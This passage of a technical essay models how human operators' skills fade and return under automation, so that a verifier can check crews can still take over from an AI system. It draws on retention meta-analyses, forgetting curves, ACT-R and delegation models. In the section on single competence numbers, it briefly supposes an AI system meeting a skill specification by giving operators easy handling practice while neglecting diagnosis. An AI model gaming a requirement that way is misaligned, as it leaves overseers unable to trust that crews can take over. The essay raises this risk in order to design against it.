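Recent work has not filled this gap. Leonidov (2025), in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, reviewed the literature and proposed a training programme, but tested no pilots. Leonidov also counted 73 cases of airliner crews losing control in flight between 2010 and 2024. In 41 of them, safety reports cited poor manual flying, late recognition of what the aircraft was doing, or wrong control movements. Because that count combines noticing with handling, an engineer cannot use it to decide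 which of the two skills to track. Leonidov also credits Casner and colleagues with finding a 30% decline in mental skills over four months, but that figure does not appear in their paper.

Some evidence supports tracking decision-making. *Recent experience and performance during a critical in-flight event* (2022) concluded that recent flying helps pilots, particularly less experienced ones, respond successfully to a critical event in the air.

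### Control rooms and maintenance

The evidence on control-room operators is thinner. Salo and Savioja studied conventional power plants with modern control rooms and found that the work had moved from running the process by hand to supervising the automation, though operators still needed to know how to run the process by hand. This supports Bainbridge's account of the job, but it doesn't show that the skill declined.

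The Center for Operator Performance, a research body for the process industries, commissioned James Henry at Lamar University to look for such a decline. He studied operators who work with advanced process control, software that continually adjusts a plant to keep it running well. Many people in the industry had long believed this software erodes skill, but they had no data. Chemical Processing titled its podcast about the project *Study Reveals Advanced Process Control Can Degrade Operator Skills*.

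The podcast also repeats an operator's remark that the software makes good operators better and bad ones worse. If he was right, average skill across a plant could hold steady while the weakest shift became unsafe. In that case, a model should track each crew separately, because whoever is on duty has to take over from the software.

The five skills also apply to control rooms, with some changes. Control Global's *Automation, Operators and the bottom line* divides an operator's intervention into detecting the problem early, testing a hypothesis about it, and acting. Acting may mean telling a colleague in the plant which equipment to adjust. In that case, handling depends on both people, and testing only the control-room operator would miss the colleague's part.

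No comparable experiment seems to exist for maintenance staff. Borrowing the pilots' results would be a mistake, because replacing a seized pump has little in common with landing an aircraft. Until someone measures the repair skill, it is safer to treat it as nondeterministic, with a wide range. Some plans will then fail verification, which gives the plant's owner a reason to pay for the measurements.

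### Why one competence number misleads

Suppose two crews at the waterworks both notice faults with probability 0.99. Crew A is good at handling (0.99) but poor at diagnosing (0.70), while Crew B is good at diagnosing (0.99) but poor at handling (0.82). Each crew's overall competence, averaged over the current mix of false readings and outages, is about 0.81.

Suppose both crews now run the plant by hand for a month, which restores handling to 0.99 but does not improve diagnosing. Crew B's overall competence rises to 0.98, while crew A's stays at 0.81. A model that tracks only overall competence has to predict the same result for both. If an engineer had set the model's recovery rate by watching crew B, the verifier would wrongly conclude that crew A was safely above a competence floor of 0.90.

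The single number for overall competence also depends on the mix of takeovers. If an attacker starts tampering with the sensors, so that nine in ten takeovers involve false readings, crew A's overall competence drops to 0.72 and crew B's stays at 0.81, even though neither crew has lost any skill.

If each skill has its own variable, the model can represent how each kind of practice affects it, and the specification can set a minimum level for each skill. An AI system then cannot make up for neglecting operators' diagnostic skills by giving them easily arranged practice in handling. The table gives a starting point for a plant or a cockpit.

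| Skill | How people exercise it | How it fails | How to test it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noticing | Following what the automation does and checking that it makes sense | Attention drifts and nobody sees a silent fault | Introduce a fault unannounced, with alerts off, and time the first response |
| Diagnosing | Cross-checking instruments and explaining odd readings | The crew believe a faulty instrument or find the cause too late | Use unfamiliar faults and time the correct diagnosis |
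| Deciding | Planning ahead and choosing when to continue, divert or shut down | The crew choose wrongly or wait too long | Run scenarios with several options and have experts judge the choice |
| Handling | Running the equipment by hand, including in hard conditions | Control becomes rough and leaves safe limits | Remove the automation and measure errors and control movements |
| Repairing | Finding and fixing faults on real equipment | The fault remains or the repair causes a new one | Set a timed repair on spare equipment and inspect the result |

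The test of diagnosis needs unfamiliar faults because people can memorise the standard ones. The Boeing 747 pilots who said they practised puzzling instrument readings in their regular training did no better than the others, and Casner and colleagues suspect that the training covers only a few familiar failures. Automation may also weaken the habits that diagnosis relies on. *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* cites research showing that automation can change where people look and make them cross-check less often.

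Existing tests often fail to separate the skills. Leonidov observes that airlines' regular checks usually include only short stretches of manual flying and seldom assess it separately from the use of automation. *Flight rules for clinical AI* cites a better example from medicine, Britain's screening programme for diabetic eye disease, which regularly measures its human graders' diagnostic accuracy.

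### Skills that can be let go

Not every lost skill is a safety problem. For example, few people can still extract a square root by hand, but this puts hardly anyone in danger. Maintaining skills that the crew would not need in any takeover wastes time they could spend on more useful ones.

Practice can also be dangerous. Pilots told Ebbatson that switching the automation off adds to their workload and makes errors more likely, while leaving it on lets their skills decay. He recommended more frequent manual flying, but said that regulators and airlines had to consider whether it would reduce safety elsewhere. An engineer who adds every conceivable skill to the model could require practice that causes more harm than it prevents.

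Someone who wants to let a skill go should have to show that no takeover on the list needs it, or that such takeovers are rare enough. A claim that no takeover needs the skill must also cover its indirect uses. For example, pilots still use mental arithmetic in a cockpit with a flight management computer. When the computer works out where to begin the descent, airlines expect the crew to check the answer with a rough calculation. The arithmetic helps the crew notice errors, so losing it would make them worse at noticing errors, which is a skill the model tracks.

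Radio-beacon navigation shows how to divide a skill before giving up part of it. An airline's pilots could perhaps stop practising beacon tuning if their aircraft had enough other ways to navigate. They would still need to know where they are and what comes next, which the 747 pilots found difficult.

An argument from reliability needs a lot of data. If a type of takeover has never happened in T years of operation, and such events occur independently at a constant rate, the 95% upper limit on that rate is about 3/T a year. To show that the waterworks crew will need to calculate a dose on paper no more than once in a thousand years, the owner would need about 3,000 years of records in which this never happened. A hundred similar plants could collect that much in 30 years, but the records would be weak evidence if all the plants ran the same software and could fail together.

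The case can be less demanding if people can relearn the skill in time. A company that withdraws an AI system with six months' notice can retrain its operators first, but a crew with ten minutes to correct a chlorine dose has no time to relearn the calculation. If the waterworks lets its operators forget the calculation, it could keep a written procedure in the control room and test it by timing someone who has never done the calculation as they try to follow it.

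## Modelling how a skill fades and returns

For each skill it tracks, the world model needs a rule that calculates a person's skill next month from their current skill and how much they practise in between. The rule has to cover both forgetting and relearning, which happen at very different speeds. It takes the amount of practice as given, although people may rely more on automation, and so practise less, as their skill falls.

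### What the retention studies measured

In a typical retention study, researchers train people, test them, and test them again after a period without practice. Reviewers use an effect size, d, to combine studies that score performance in different ways. It is the average score on the later test minus the average score at the end of training, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's scores vary. A d of −1 means the average score fell by one standard deviation.

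The best-known review, *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998), collected 189 results, dropped 11 as outliers and grouped the rest by how long the skill had gone unused.

| Time without practice | Results | Average d |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Less than 1 day | 3 | 0.02 |
| 1 to 7 days | 89 | −1.01 |
| 8 to 14 days | 13 | −1.52 |
| 15 to 28 days | 19 | −0.93 |
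| 29 to 90 days | 33 | −0.65 |
| 91 to 180 days | 7 | −1.39 |
| 181 to 365 days | 11 | −1.03 |
| More than 365 days | 3 | −1.27 |

An engineer can't draw a forgetting curve through these figures. People appear to lose more in two weeks than in three months, probably because each row covers different tasks. Arthur and colleagues had hoped to fit a curve but decided their data were too unevenly distributed. Half the results come from gaps of a week or less, and only three from gaps of more than a year.

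The paper's discussion section also states, misleadingly, that after a year the average participant performed at less than 92% of their earlier level. The figure comes from a d of −1.4, which means that the average person now scores lower than about 92% of people who have just finished training. A model that multiplied skill by 0.92 for each year of disuse would therefore greatly underestimate the decay.

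Performance fell more on cognitive tasks than on physical ones, with an average d of −1.15 against −0.75 over all lengths of disuse. This fits the airline pilots who could still fly by hand but made serious errors in navigation. However, 61 of the 109 cognitive results came from a single kind of artificial laboratory task, so the cognitive figure may not apply to diagnosing a fault at a waterworks. Accuracy fell more (−1.00) than speed (−0.32), and the loss was almost as large on natural tasks (−0.93) as on artificial ones (−0.98).

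The biggest difference was between people later tested in the same conditions as their training (−0.94) and people tested in different conditions (−2.07). Only four results support the second figure, but it is worrying because real emergencies rarely resemble training sessions.

Reviewers disagree about whether people forget fixed sequences, such as a preflight check, faster than continuous tasks, such as steering. Arthur and colleagues found that people lost more skill on continuous tasks, but most of those tasks were also cognitive. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a later meta-analysis, found the opposite. Modellers would be unwise to base a decay rate on this distinction.

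### A straight line and a pass mark

*A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) used far more data, with 1,352 effect sizes from 457 sources. It included only skills that involve movement, so its results apply more to handling and repairing than to diagnosing. When Tatel repeated the 1998 analysis for these skills alone, using studies from the same period, the accuracy loss in the first week shrank to −0.13. After more than a year the loss was −2.51, though that figure is based on only seven results.

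Tatel treated time as continuous and found that accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations a month, and speed by 0.06. Measures that combined the two also fell by 0.06. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), the published version of this work, estimates that people lose half their gains from training after about 6.5 months for accuracy, 13 months for speed and 11 months for combined measures. Occasional chances to perform the task slowed the loss of accuracy by about 0.06 standard deviations a month, which suggests that even infrequent practice helps a lot.

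These are averages over very different studies. The length of disuse explained only about 14% of the variation between studies in accuracy loss. Nearly half the gaps were shorter than a week, and the analysis stopped at 24 months because Tatel excluded two studies with much longer gaps as outliers. Curves fitted the accuracy data better than straight lines, but he rejected them because they implied that skill sometimes rises without practice.

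An engineer has to convert an effect size into a probability before using it to model competence. Suppose a takeover goes well if the operator performs above some pass mark, and 98% of newly trained operators do. If scores follow a bell curve whose width doesn't change, the average operator starts 2.05 standard deviations above the mark. If that distance shrinks by 0.08 standard deviations a month, the share of operators above the mark falls to 97.6% after one month, 94% after six, 86% after twelve and 55% after twenty-four.

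The loss therefore accelerates over these two years, whereas in the earlier plant example competence fell fastest at the start. Competence falls by only 0.4 percentage points in the first month, compared with two points at the plant, and rounding could easily hide so small a change in a short check. It is safer to use the distance from the pass mark as the state variable, since it falls by the same amount every month, and to calculate competence from it.

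### Two forgetting curves and what they predict

Researchers often describe forgetting with an exponential curve or a power law. Let s(t) be the share of the skill that remains after t months without practice.

The exponential curve is

s(t) = L + (1 − L) exp(−kt),

where k sets the speed and L is the residual level, the part of the skill that never fades. (L describes the person. A competence floor is a requirement that someone imposes.) If L is zero, the person loses the same fraction of the remaining skill every month. With a fixed L and k, the present level is the only state variable the rule needs.

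The power law is

s(t) = (1 + t)^(−b),

where a larger b means faster forgetting. Here the monthly loss shrinks as time passes, even as a fraction of what remains. The rule for the next month is

skill next month = skill now × ((1 + t)/(2 + t))^b,

so the model has to carry t as well as the skill.

Suppose a test shows that an operator retains 80% of a skill after six months. This gives k = 0.037 for an exponential curve that falls to zero and b = 0.115 for the power law. All the curves in the table pass through this measurement.

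| Months without practice | Exponential to zero | Exponential to a residual 50% | Power law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 96% | 96% | 92% |
| 6 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 12 | 64% | 68% | 75% |
| 24 | 41% | 56% | 69% |
| 60 | 11% | 50% | 62% |

After five years the operator has either lost nearly everything or kept most of it, and the six-month test can't tell us which.

The choice of curve matters even for a check only one month ahead. For the month after the test, the exponential to zero predicts a loss of 2.9 percentage points and the power law a loss of 1.2. If the specification requires at least 70% of the skill, the operator is due for practice after about 10 months under the exponential and 21 under the power law. *Skill Acquisition and Retention in Training*, a review for the Australian army, likewise found that a training model's results depend greatly on how it represents the gain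 and loss of skill.

For cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), *The Effect of “Online–Simulation–Bedside” Three-Step Teaching Method in Team Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Skills* cites a longer-term study of 205 medical students, in which average retention was 90% after one month, 74% after 18, 62% after 30 and 61% after 42. If we fit both curves to the 18-month figure, the exponential to zero predicts 50% at 42 months and the power law predicts 68%, so the observed 61% lies between them. Retention barely fell after 30 months, which looks like a residual level. But the study was cross-sectional, with different students tested at each point, so the last group may have been better than the others.

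Another reason not to infer one person's curve from group averages is that people forget at different rates. Suppose half the operators lose 10% of their remaining skill every month and the other half lose 1%. The group average falls by 5.5% in the first month but by only 1.8% in the month after the second year, because by then the slower forgetters hold most of the remaining skill. The average's decline slows much as a power law does, although no individual's rate of forgetting has changed. A model that gave everyone the average curve would miss the operators who are losing their skill fastest.

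An engineer who doesn't know which curve is right can leave the choice nondeterministic and require the proof to hold for every curve. The power law gives the lowest skill for the first few months, and the exponential to zero gives the lowest after that. With this approach, practice is due as soon as any curve reaches the limit, which is after about 10 months for the 70% requirement. Testing the operators again just before then could show whether the practice can wait.

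### Models that remember past practice

Neither curve accounts for how someone practised. Psychologists have long known that people remember better if they spread their practice out (the spacing effect). *Training interval, feedback, and retention in cardiopulmonary resuscitation education*, a systematic review, found that people also retained CPR better after spaced training than after a single session, though many of the studies followed people only briefly and several had a moderate or high risk of bias.

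The amount of practice should matter too. Earlier reviewers had considered overlearning, which means training beyond the first success, the most important influence on retention. Arthur and colleagues found a weak effect, but only 30 of their results included the amount of overlearning, and those amounts covered a narrow range.

ACT-R, a computer model of human thought, represents each practice separately. Its base-level activation, a measure of how easily a memory comes to mind, is

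B = ln(t₁^(−d) + t₂^(−d) + … + tₙ^(−d)),

where n is the number of past practices, tⱼ is the time since practice j, and d is now a decay rate, usually 0.5, instead of an effect size. Every practice adds some strength, and each addition fades according to a power law.

A model can't store only today's activation in place of this record, because two operators with the same activation can lose a skill at different rates. For example, Ana practised a procedure once, a month ago, which gives a strength of 1^(−0.5) = 1. Ben practised it four times in one week, sixteen months ago, which gives 4 × 16^(−0.5), also 1, so their activation is the same today. If neither practises for another nine months, Ana's strength falls to 0.32 and Ben's only to 0.80.

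With a fixed d, as Anderson acknowledged, ACT-R has no mechanism that would produce a spacing effect. Pavlik and Anderson, in *Practice and forgetting effects on vocabulary memory*, solved this by giving each practice its own decay rate,

dⱼ = a + c exp(m),

where m is the activation at the moment of practice and a and c are constants. Someone who practises while the memory is still fresh has a high m, so what that session adds fades quickly. They fitted the model to people learning Japanese vocabulary, which is a long way from operating a plant.

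*KT Learning Lab 5*, a teaching resource, gives the formula P = 1/(1 + exp((τ − m)/s)) for the probability of recalling an item with activation m. The threshold τ reflects how hard the item is, and s sets how sharply the probability rises as activation passes τ.

The Predictive Performance Equation uses a similar conversion but a simpler account of memory. Its activation is

M = N^c × T^(−d),

where N is the number of practices, c is a learning rate, usually 0.1, and T is an average of the times since each practice that gives recent ones more weight. The decay rate d depends on the gaps between practices:

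d = b + m × the average of 1/ln(gap + e),

where b and m are constants to fit and e is about 2.718. Long gaps make the average smaller and so slow the forgetting. With b = 0.05 and m = 0.2, chosen only for illustration, practising every day gives a d of 0.20, and practising every 30 days gives 0.11. When T reaches 180 days, the factor T^(−d) is 0.35 for the daily schedule and 0.57 for the monthly one.

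Researchers at the US Air Force Research Laboratory and the RAND Corporation developed this equation. In *Evaluating the Theoretic Adequacy and Applied Potential of Computational Models*, Walsh, Gluck and colleagues (2018) compared it with two other models of the spacing effect and judged that it performed well on theoretical and practical criteria. They were assessing their own model, so an independent test would carry more weight. Gluck, Jastrzembski and Krusmark report that researchers have validated the equation on tasks ranging from word pairs to medical skills.

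*Parameter correlations in the predictive performance equation* found that the equation's structure makes its fitted constants correlated, so an error in one can hide an error in another even when the equation fits the data well. An engineer therefore shouldn't treat the fitted decay constant as a direct measurement of how fast someone forgets.

### Compressing the practice record

A state that grows every time somebody practises is hard for a verifier to handle. *Comparing Model Variants Across Experimental and Naturalistic Data Sets* describes the spacing components of the Predictive Performance Equation as summaries of a person's entire learning history. N and the average gap term are easy to update, but T is not. T is a weighted average whose weights shift as the practices age, and the shift depends on the date of each practice, so the state has to include every date.

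One way round this is to replace each power law with a sum of exponentials, since an exponential needs only one number. For the power law in the table,

(1 + t)^(−0.115) ≈ 0.23 exp(−t/3) + 0.77 exp(−t/280).

The two sides differ by less than two percentage points throughout the first five years. After that the approximation falls faster than the power law, which errs on the safe side. If each practice adds strength that fades in this way, and all of them fade at the same rate, the model can keep one fast total and one slow total for each person:

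- fast total next month = 0.717 × fast total now + 0.23 × practices this month
- slow total next month = 0.996 × slow total now + 0.77 × practices this month

These two numbers replace the whole list of dates. They also distinguish Ana from Ben, because more of Ana's strength is in the fast total and will soon disappear. To keep the proof valid, the engineer has to subtract the largest possible approximation error from the predicted strength before calculating competence.

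If the decay rate depends on spacing, the model needs a pair of totals for each of several rates, or it can assume the fastest rate for everyone and ignore the benefit of well-spaced practice. Even with a single rate, each skill needs two variables instead of one. Five skills then need ten variables per person, which have 10²⁰ possible combinations if each variable has 100 levels. For a skill that people practise at regular intervals, a single exponential with a cautious rate may be the better choice.

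### Relearning and savings

Someone who has lost a skill usually regains it faster than a novice learns it. Psychologists call the difference savings and measure it as the share of the original learning time that the person no longer needs.

Tatel recounts early experiments in which psychologists used themselves as subjects. Edgar Swift reported in 1906 that he had practised typing for 50 days, stopped for two years and 35 days, and then retrained for 11 days. If he needed those 11 days to regain his old speed, his savings were (50 − 11)/50, or 78%. Another experimenter learned to type over five months of daily practice and retested himself 25 years later and again after 50 years, when he was over 80. In these early studies, people performed worse at first after a long break but took less time to relearn the skill than they had taken to learn it.

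These experiments involved very few people and simple tasks, so they don't justify using 78% in a waterworks model, but they do support modelling relearning separately from forgetting. Bainbridge wrote that an expert who has only monitored a plant may have become a novice again. Such an expert may perform like a novice on the first attempt and still need less time to retrain than a novice needs to learn.

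Suppose lapsed operators and novices both start with a competence of 0.50, and practice can raise it to 0.98. Each day of practice closes 22% of the remaining gap for a lapsed operator and 5.4% for a novice. The lapsed operator reaches 0.95 in about 11 days and the novice in 50, as in Swift's case. The plant's owner plans to withdraw its AI system and will give the operators 30 days to prepare. The specification requires them to have a competence of 0.90 when they take over.

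A model without savings assumes that everyone learns at the novice's rate. It predicts that the lapsed operators will reach only 0.89 in 30 days, when they would really reach 0.98, and so it rules out the plan because it overstates how permanent their loss is. In viability theory's terms, it leaves out some states that belong in the recoverable set, and the owner may have to pay for practice that the crew doesn't need.

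Modelling recovery as instant is a more dangerous mistake. The model resets competence to 0.98 as soon as practice begins, so it would also pass a plan that gave the operators a single day of practice. After that day, their competence would really be about 0.61, so they would fail 39% of takeovers. They need eight days to reach 0.90.

Many retention studies make a similar mistake. If a study averages ten attempts on the later test, people may be relearning by the third, and the average hides how badly they did on the first. Tatel found that 378 of the 1,352 effect sizes showed people improving after the break, and 122 of these followed a break of more than a week. He thinks relearning during the test is one reason, and that the true losses may be larger than his estimates. In CPR, the first compressions may decide whether the patient lives, and the first actions in a takeover may also decide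 its outcome. The model should therefore base its estimate of competence on first attempts and use later attempts only to estimate the speed of recovery.

The lapsed operator and the novice have the same competence today but different futures, so the model needs another state variable to record whether a person has ever mastered the skill. The rule for one person then has two parts:

- without practice, competence moves towards its residual level at the forgetting rate;
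- with practice, competence moves towards its maximum at a rate that depends on past mastery.

Tracking past mastery also separates two of the losses described at the start, skill decay and skills never acquired. When a newcomer who has only watched the automation replaces a retiring operator, the crew loses the operator's relearning savings as well as their present skill. If the operator was badly out of practice, the crew's average competence may hardly change at first, but the crew will now take much longer to retrain.

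It isn't clear how long savings last in skills as complicated as running a plant. Until someone measures this, the engineer could let a lapsed operator's recovery rate take any value between the novice's and the measured expert's. The verifier would then have to assume the novice's rate and reject the 30-day plan. The owner could get the plan accepted by giving about five weeks' notice, or by retraining a few lapsed operators early and recording how long they take.

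## Modelling reliance on AI and human skill together

The rule for skill decay in the last section takes the amount of practice as given, but at a real plant, practice depends partly on how good the AI system is. People hand over more of a task when the AI system does it better than they do, which leaves them with less practice. As their skill falls, the AI system looks better by comparison, so they hand over even more. To predict this loop, the world model needs another state variable for delegation, the share of the task that people hand to automation.

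### Skill when delegation is fixed

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, describe a person who faces a long run of similar tasks. The person's skill s lies between 0 and 1, where 1 is the best possible performance. They delegate a share p of the tasks and do the rest themselves. Their skill changes at the rate

ds/dt = s(1 − s) × [(1 − p)(1 − s) − D p s].

The first term in the square brackets represents learning. It grows with the share of tasks the person does and with how far their skill is from perfect, on the assumption that people learn from their errors. The second term represents forgetting, and the decay strength D sets how fast skill fades on delegated tasks relative to how fast practice builds it. The factor s(1 − s) keeps skill between 0 and 1. The researchers chose it for mathematical reasons and don't claim that people learn in exactly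 this way.

If p never changes, learning and forgetting balance when

s = (1 − p)/(1 − p + Dp).

With p = 0.3 and D = 2, skill settles at 0.7/1.3, or about 0.54. It would settle at 0.82 if the person delegated a tenth of the tasks and at 0.33 if they delegated half. Any starting skill above zero leads to the same level, so a novice and an expert who both delegate 30% of their tasks eventually become equally skilled. The level falls gradually as delegation increases, with no sudden collapse.

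### Two outcomes when delegation responds to performance

Huang and Vishnoi then let delegation depend on results. They measure performance by its loss, the average cost of errors. The loss on a task is (1 − s)² if the person does it and (1 − a)² if an AI system with skill a does it. Delegation changes at the rate

dp/dt = κ p(1 − p) × [(1 − s)² − (1 − a)²],

where κ sets how quickly people adjust. Delegation rises while the AI system does better than the person and falls while it does worse. People in this model never look ahead. They respond only to who does the task better today.

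Nearly every starting point now leads to one of two outcomes, either full skill with no delegation or zero skill with full delegation. Between them lies a saddle point, where skill and delegation both stand still but almost any disturbance sends them towards one outcome or the other. At the saddle point, the person is exactly as skilled as the AI system and delegation is

p = (1 − a)/(1 − a + Da).

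For an AI skill of 0.5 and D = 2, the saddle point is at a skill of 0.5 and a delegation of one third.

A boundary curve runs through this point. It gives the critical level of delegation for each level of skill, and a person who delegates more than that ends up with no skill. Suppose two operators have a skill of 0.5 and use an equally good AI system. The first delegates 32% of the tasks and the second 35%. If these shares were fixed, the operators would end up with almost the same skill, 0.52 and 0.48. When delegation responds to performance, the first operator reaches full skill and the second loses all skill.

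The critical level rises with skill, so novices are in more danger than experts. With κ = 3, the researchers' approximate formula for the curve gives a critical level of about 24% for a skill of 0.4 and 43% for a skill of 0.6.

Huang and Vishnoi prove all this for their equations. They first rule out cycles, so every path eventually settles. They then show that a person who starts with less skill or more delegation can never be ahead later. Each level of skill therefore has a single critical delegation, and the outcome switches only once as delegation rises.

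### Why a better AI system makes skill loss more likely

An operator with a skill of 0.6 outperforms an AI system with a skill of 0.5 and gradually takes tasks back from it, but would do worse than an AI system with a skill of 0.8 and gradually give it more tasks. Huang and Vishnoi prove that, at every level of operator skill, the critical delegation never rises as the AI system improves, and that it approaches zero as the AI system approaches perfection. The region that ends in low skill therefore grows.

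People's beliefs about the AI system have the same effect. If they overestimate its ability, they delegate as much as they would to a better system, and the boundary moves in the same way.

Upgrading an AI system can push operators above their critical delegation, even if they start with the same skill and delegate the same share of tasks. Suppose an operator has a skill of 0.8 and delegates 20% of the tasks to an AI system with a skill of 0.5, again with D = 2. The critical delegation is at least one third, so the operator is safe. If the plant's owner then installs an AI system with a skill of 0.8, the operator's critical delegation drops to 11%, and their skill starts to fall towards zero.

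Performance improves at once, with the average loss falling from 0.082 to 0.040. The operator's skill is falling when the new system arrives, but it was falling just as fast under the old one, because the skill equation doesn't contain *a*. However, delegation was shrinking under the old system, so the operator would soon have started to improve, whereas under the new one it starts to grow as soon as the operator's skill drops below 0.8. A very short check of skill loss alone could hardly distinguish the two situations.

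Performance can keep improving right up to the bad outcome. The next table shows results for a newcomer who has a skill of 0.4 and delegates 20% of the tasks to an AI system with a skill of 0.8. The figures are numerical solutions of the two equations with D = 2 and κ = 3, and the unit of time is arbitrary. The last column gives the loss for an identical newcomer who has no AI system.

| Time | Skill | Delegation | Loss with AI | Loss without AI |
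| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 0.14 | above 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

At first even the newcomer's skill improves. A manager who watched the quality of the work would see steady progress throughout, and would notice a problem only by comparing the newcomer with someone who worked alone.

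Huang and Vishnoi prove that this reversal always happens. Anyone who starts out less skilled than the AI system eventually performs worse with it than they would have without it, although the difference fades if they are on the safe side of the boundary. The proof assumes that practice alone would make anyone perfect, and therefore better than any imperfect AI system. If an AI system is better than people can ever become, they may always perform better with it than without it, and their lost skill then matters only when they have to take over from it.

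### Loss that is hard to reverse

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, built a similar model in which learning requires existing skill. They argue that nobody can learn calculus without algebra. In the letters used above, their equations are

ds/dt = α(s + ε)(1 − s)(1 − p) − βsp

dp/dt = p(1 − p) × [γ(a − s) + δp̄].

Here α is the speed of learning, β the speed of forgetting and γ the speed at which people respond to the gap between their skill and the AI system's. The term δp̄ represents social pressure, which makes people delegate more when the average delegation p̄ around them is high. The small number ε, set at 0.01, lets someone with no skill begin to learn.

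The equations again have two stable outcomes with a saddle point between them. The outcome where humans keep full skill and delegate nothing remains stable whenever AI skill is below 1, so the equations alone don't imply that human skill collapses once AI skill reaches some level below 1.

Park and colleagues found the threshold near 0.85 by simulating 100 people for 200 steps, with random disturbances, 50 times at each of 50 levels of AI skill. In 5% of the steps the AI system was unavailable and everyone had to work alone. Average human skill at the end stayed above 0.80 when AI skill was below 0.80, but it was 0.59 at an AI skill of 0.85, 0.16 at 0.90 and 0.05 at 0.95. Human skill fell most steeply near an AI skill of 0.85, and this point moved between about 0.82 and 0.92 when the researchers changed the other constants.

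They explain that random disturbances push people across the boundary before the good outcome stops being stable. But everyone in the simulation starts with a skill of about 0.8 and a delegation of about 0.1. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, each starting point has its own critical level of AI skill, at which the boundary passes through that point. The threshold of 0.85 may therefore depend as much on where the simulated people began as on AI, and a crew with a skill of 0.6 would probably have a lower threshold. The simulation also sets the share of tasks that the AI system can do to 0.7, a parameter that does not appear in the printed equations.

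Park and colleagues' equation doesn't support their claims that the low-skill outcome is nearly absorbing and that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover. They estimate in their supplement that climbing from zero skill to 0.5 after the removal of all AI would take about 2,000 steps. Solving the equation with the same constants (α = 0.05 and ε = 0.01) gives about 92 steps, because learning speeds up as soon as there is some skill to build on. At their usual forgetting speed of 0.03, full delegation also takes about 92 steps to bring skill down from 0.8 to 0.05.

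The low-skill state is hard to leave mainly because the AI system is still available and people keep delegating to it. If ε were exactly zero, a person with no skill could never learn anything, but this would follow directly from the form of the learning term. The evidence on relearning in the last section also counts against assuming this for individuals, since people usually regain a lost skill faster than they first learned it. The assumption is more plausible for an organisation in which nobody is left to teach.

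Park and colleagues report that mandatory practice, in which people must do 20% of tasks without AI, "preserves 92% more capability" than their baseline. When the AI's skill is 0.90, people end with a skill of 0.305 instead of 0.159. But the simulated people began at about 0.8, so they still lose more than 60% of their skill. Even 40% mandatory practice leaves them at 0.528, barely above the 0.5 that the researchers treat as resilient.

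Regular failures of the AI system had a similar effect, because they forced people to practise. Final skill was 0.127 without any failures and 0.346 when the AI system was unavailable a quarter of the time. All these figures are simulated. The researchers fitted their forgetting rates to published studies, but they say that current evidence does not support the model's structural predictions and that the threshold is a hypothesis.

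### What the results owe to the chosen equations

Huang and Vishnoi changed several of their assumptions to see which results still held. Every version below still had two separate outcomes, but the details changed.

| Changed assumption | Effect | Support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disuse brings skill down to a default level instead of zero | The low outcome has that default skill | Proved |
| People learn something from the AI system's work | The low outcome rises, for example to 0.27 | Outcome derived, boundary simulated |
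| The AI system's results depend partly on the user's skill | The boundary changes shape | Mostly simulated |
| The person has two skills that fade at different speeds | The boundary becomes a surface, and the slower-fading skill stays higher on the way down | Simulated |
| The AI system keeps improving | The boundary moves down and can overtake people who were safe | Simulated |

The figure of 0.27 assumes an AI skill of 0.8, D = 2 and a pull of strength 1 towards the AI's skill. A crew at 0.27 would still be unfit for most takeovers, so the exact endpoint matters less than which side of the boundary the crew is on.

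All these versions still assume that people have no preferred amount of delegation, so even a small advantage for the AI system makes them delegate more and more until nothing is left to delegate. If people instead settled at delegating 30% of the work because they liked doing some of it themselves, their skill would level off too, as it does when delegation is fixed. Researchers could test the assumption by recording whether delegation levels off among long-term users of an AI system.

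### Models that reach different conclusions

Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, replace habit with foresight. A manager or worker chooses how much to use AI, knows that use erodes skill, and tries to maximise total output over time while valuing early output more than late output. Let u be the share of work done with AI and M the worker's maximum skill. Skill then changes at the rate

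ds/dt = κ[M(1 − u) − s],

where κ is now the speed of learning and forgetting. A worker who uses AI half the time ends up with half of their potential skill. A worker with no skill who stops using AI learns at full speed, so nothing in this equation resembles the slow start in Park and colleagues' model.

A decision-maker who foresees a long-run loss of output may still accept it. Suppose an AI tool benefits novices and experts equally. With one choice of constants (M = 1, κ = 0.3, a discount rate of 0.1 and an output of 1 without AI), the best choice is to use the tool for 12.5% of the work. Output rises by 11% at first, but as skill erodes it settles 1.6% below its starting level. The decision-maker accepts this because the gains come early. In this case the worker's starting skill doesn't affect the final outcome, so there is no skill threshold to keep workers above.

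Caosun and Aral find that when the AI tool's contribution depends less on the worker's expertise, workers can diverge permanently, with experienced workers reaching their full potential and novices losing all their skill. Huang and Vishnoi's main equations describe an AI system whose results don't depend on the user at all, so the two models disagree less than they appear to. An engineer can judge whether a plant has a boundary by asking how much the AI system's results depend on the operator.

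James Siderius, Alva Taylor and Robert Shumsky of Dartmouth College disagree about which AI systems are dangerous. Taylor and Shumsky explained their model in the Tuck School of Business podcast *When AI Leads to Skill Decay*. In their model, moderately reliable AI systems are the most dangerous. People check an AI system that is predictably bad, and checking matters little for one that is perfect. When a system is moderately reliable, workers are tempted to pass on its output unchecked because they don't bear the full cost of errors. A better AI system can then reduce profits, because the firm has to pay workers more to stay attentive.

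The other models imply that skill suffers more as AI gets better. Both views can be right, because the Dartmouth model concerns the quality of work done with the AI system, while a human takeover from the system depends on what people can do without it. Nobody needs to check a perfect AI system's work, but a crew still needs the skill to run the plant during an outage. For a safety specification about takeovers, the danger therefore remains even as AI approaches perfection.

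The Dartmouth researchers also warn that making a skill easier to relearn can make people less vigilant, since they expect to catch up later. If so, operators at a plant that announces generous refresher courses might delegate more to AI, and a verifier that counted only the benefit of the courses would be too optimistic.

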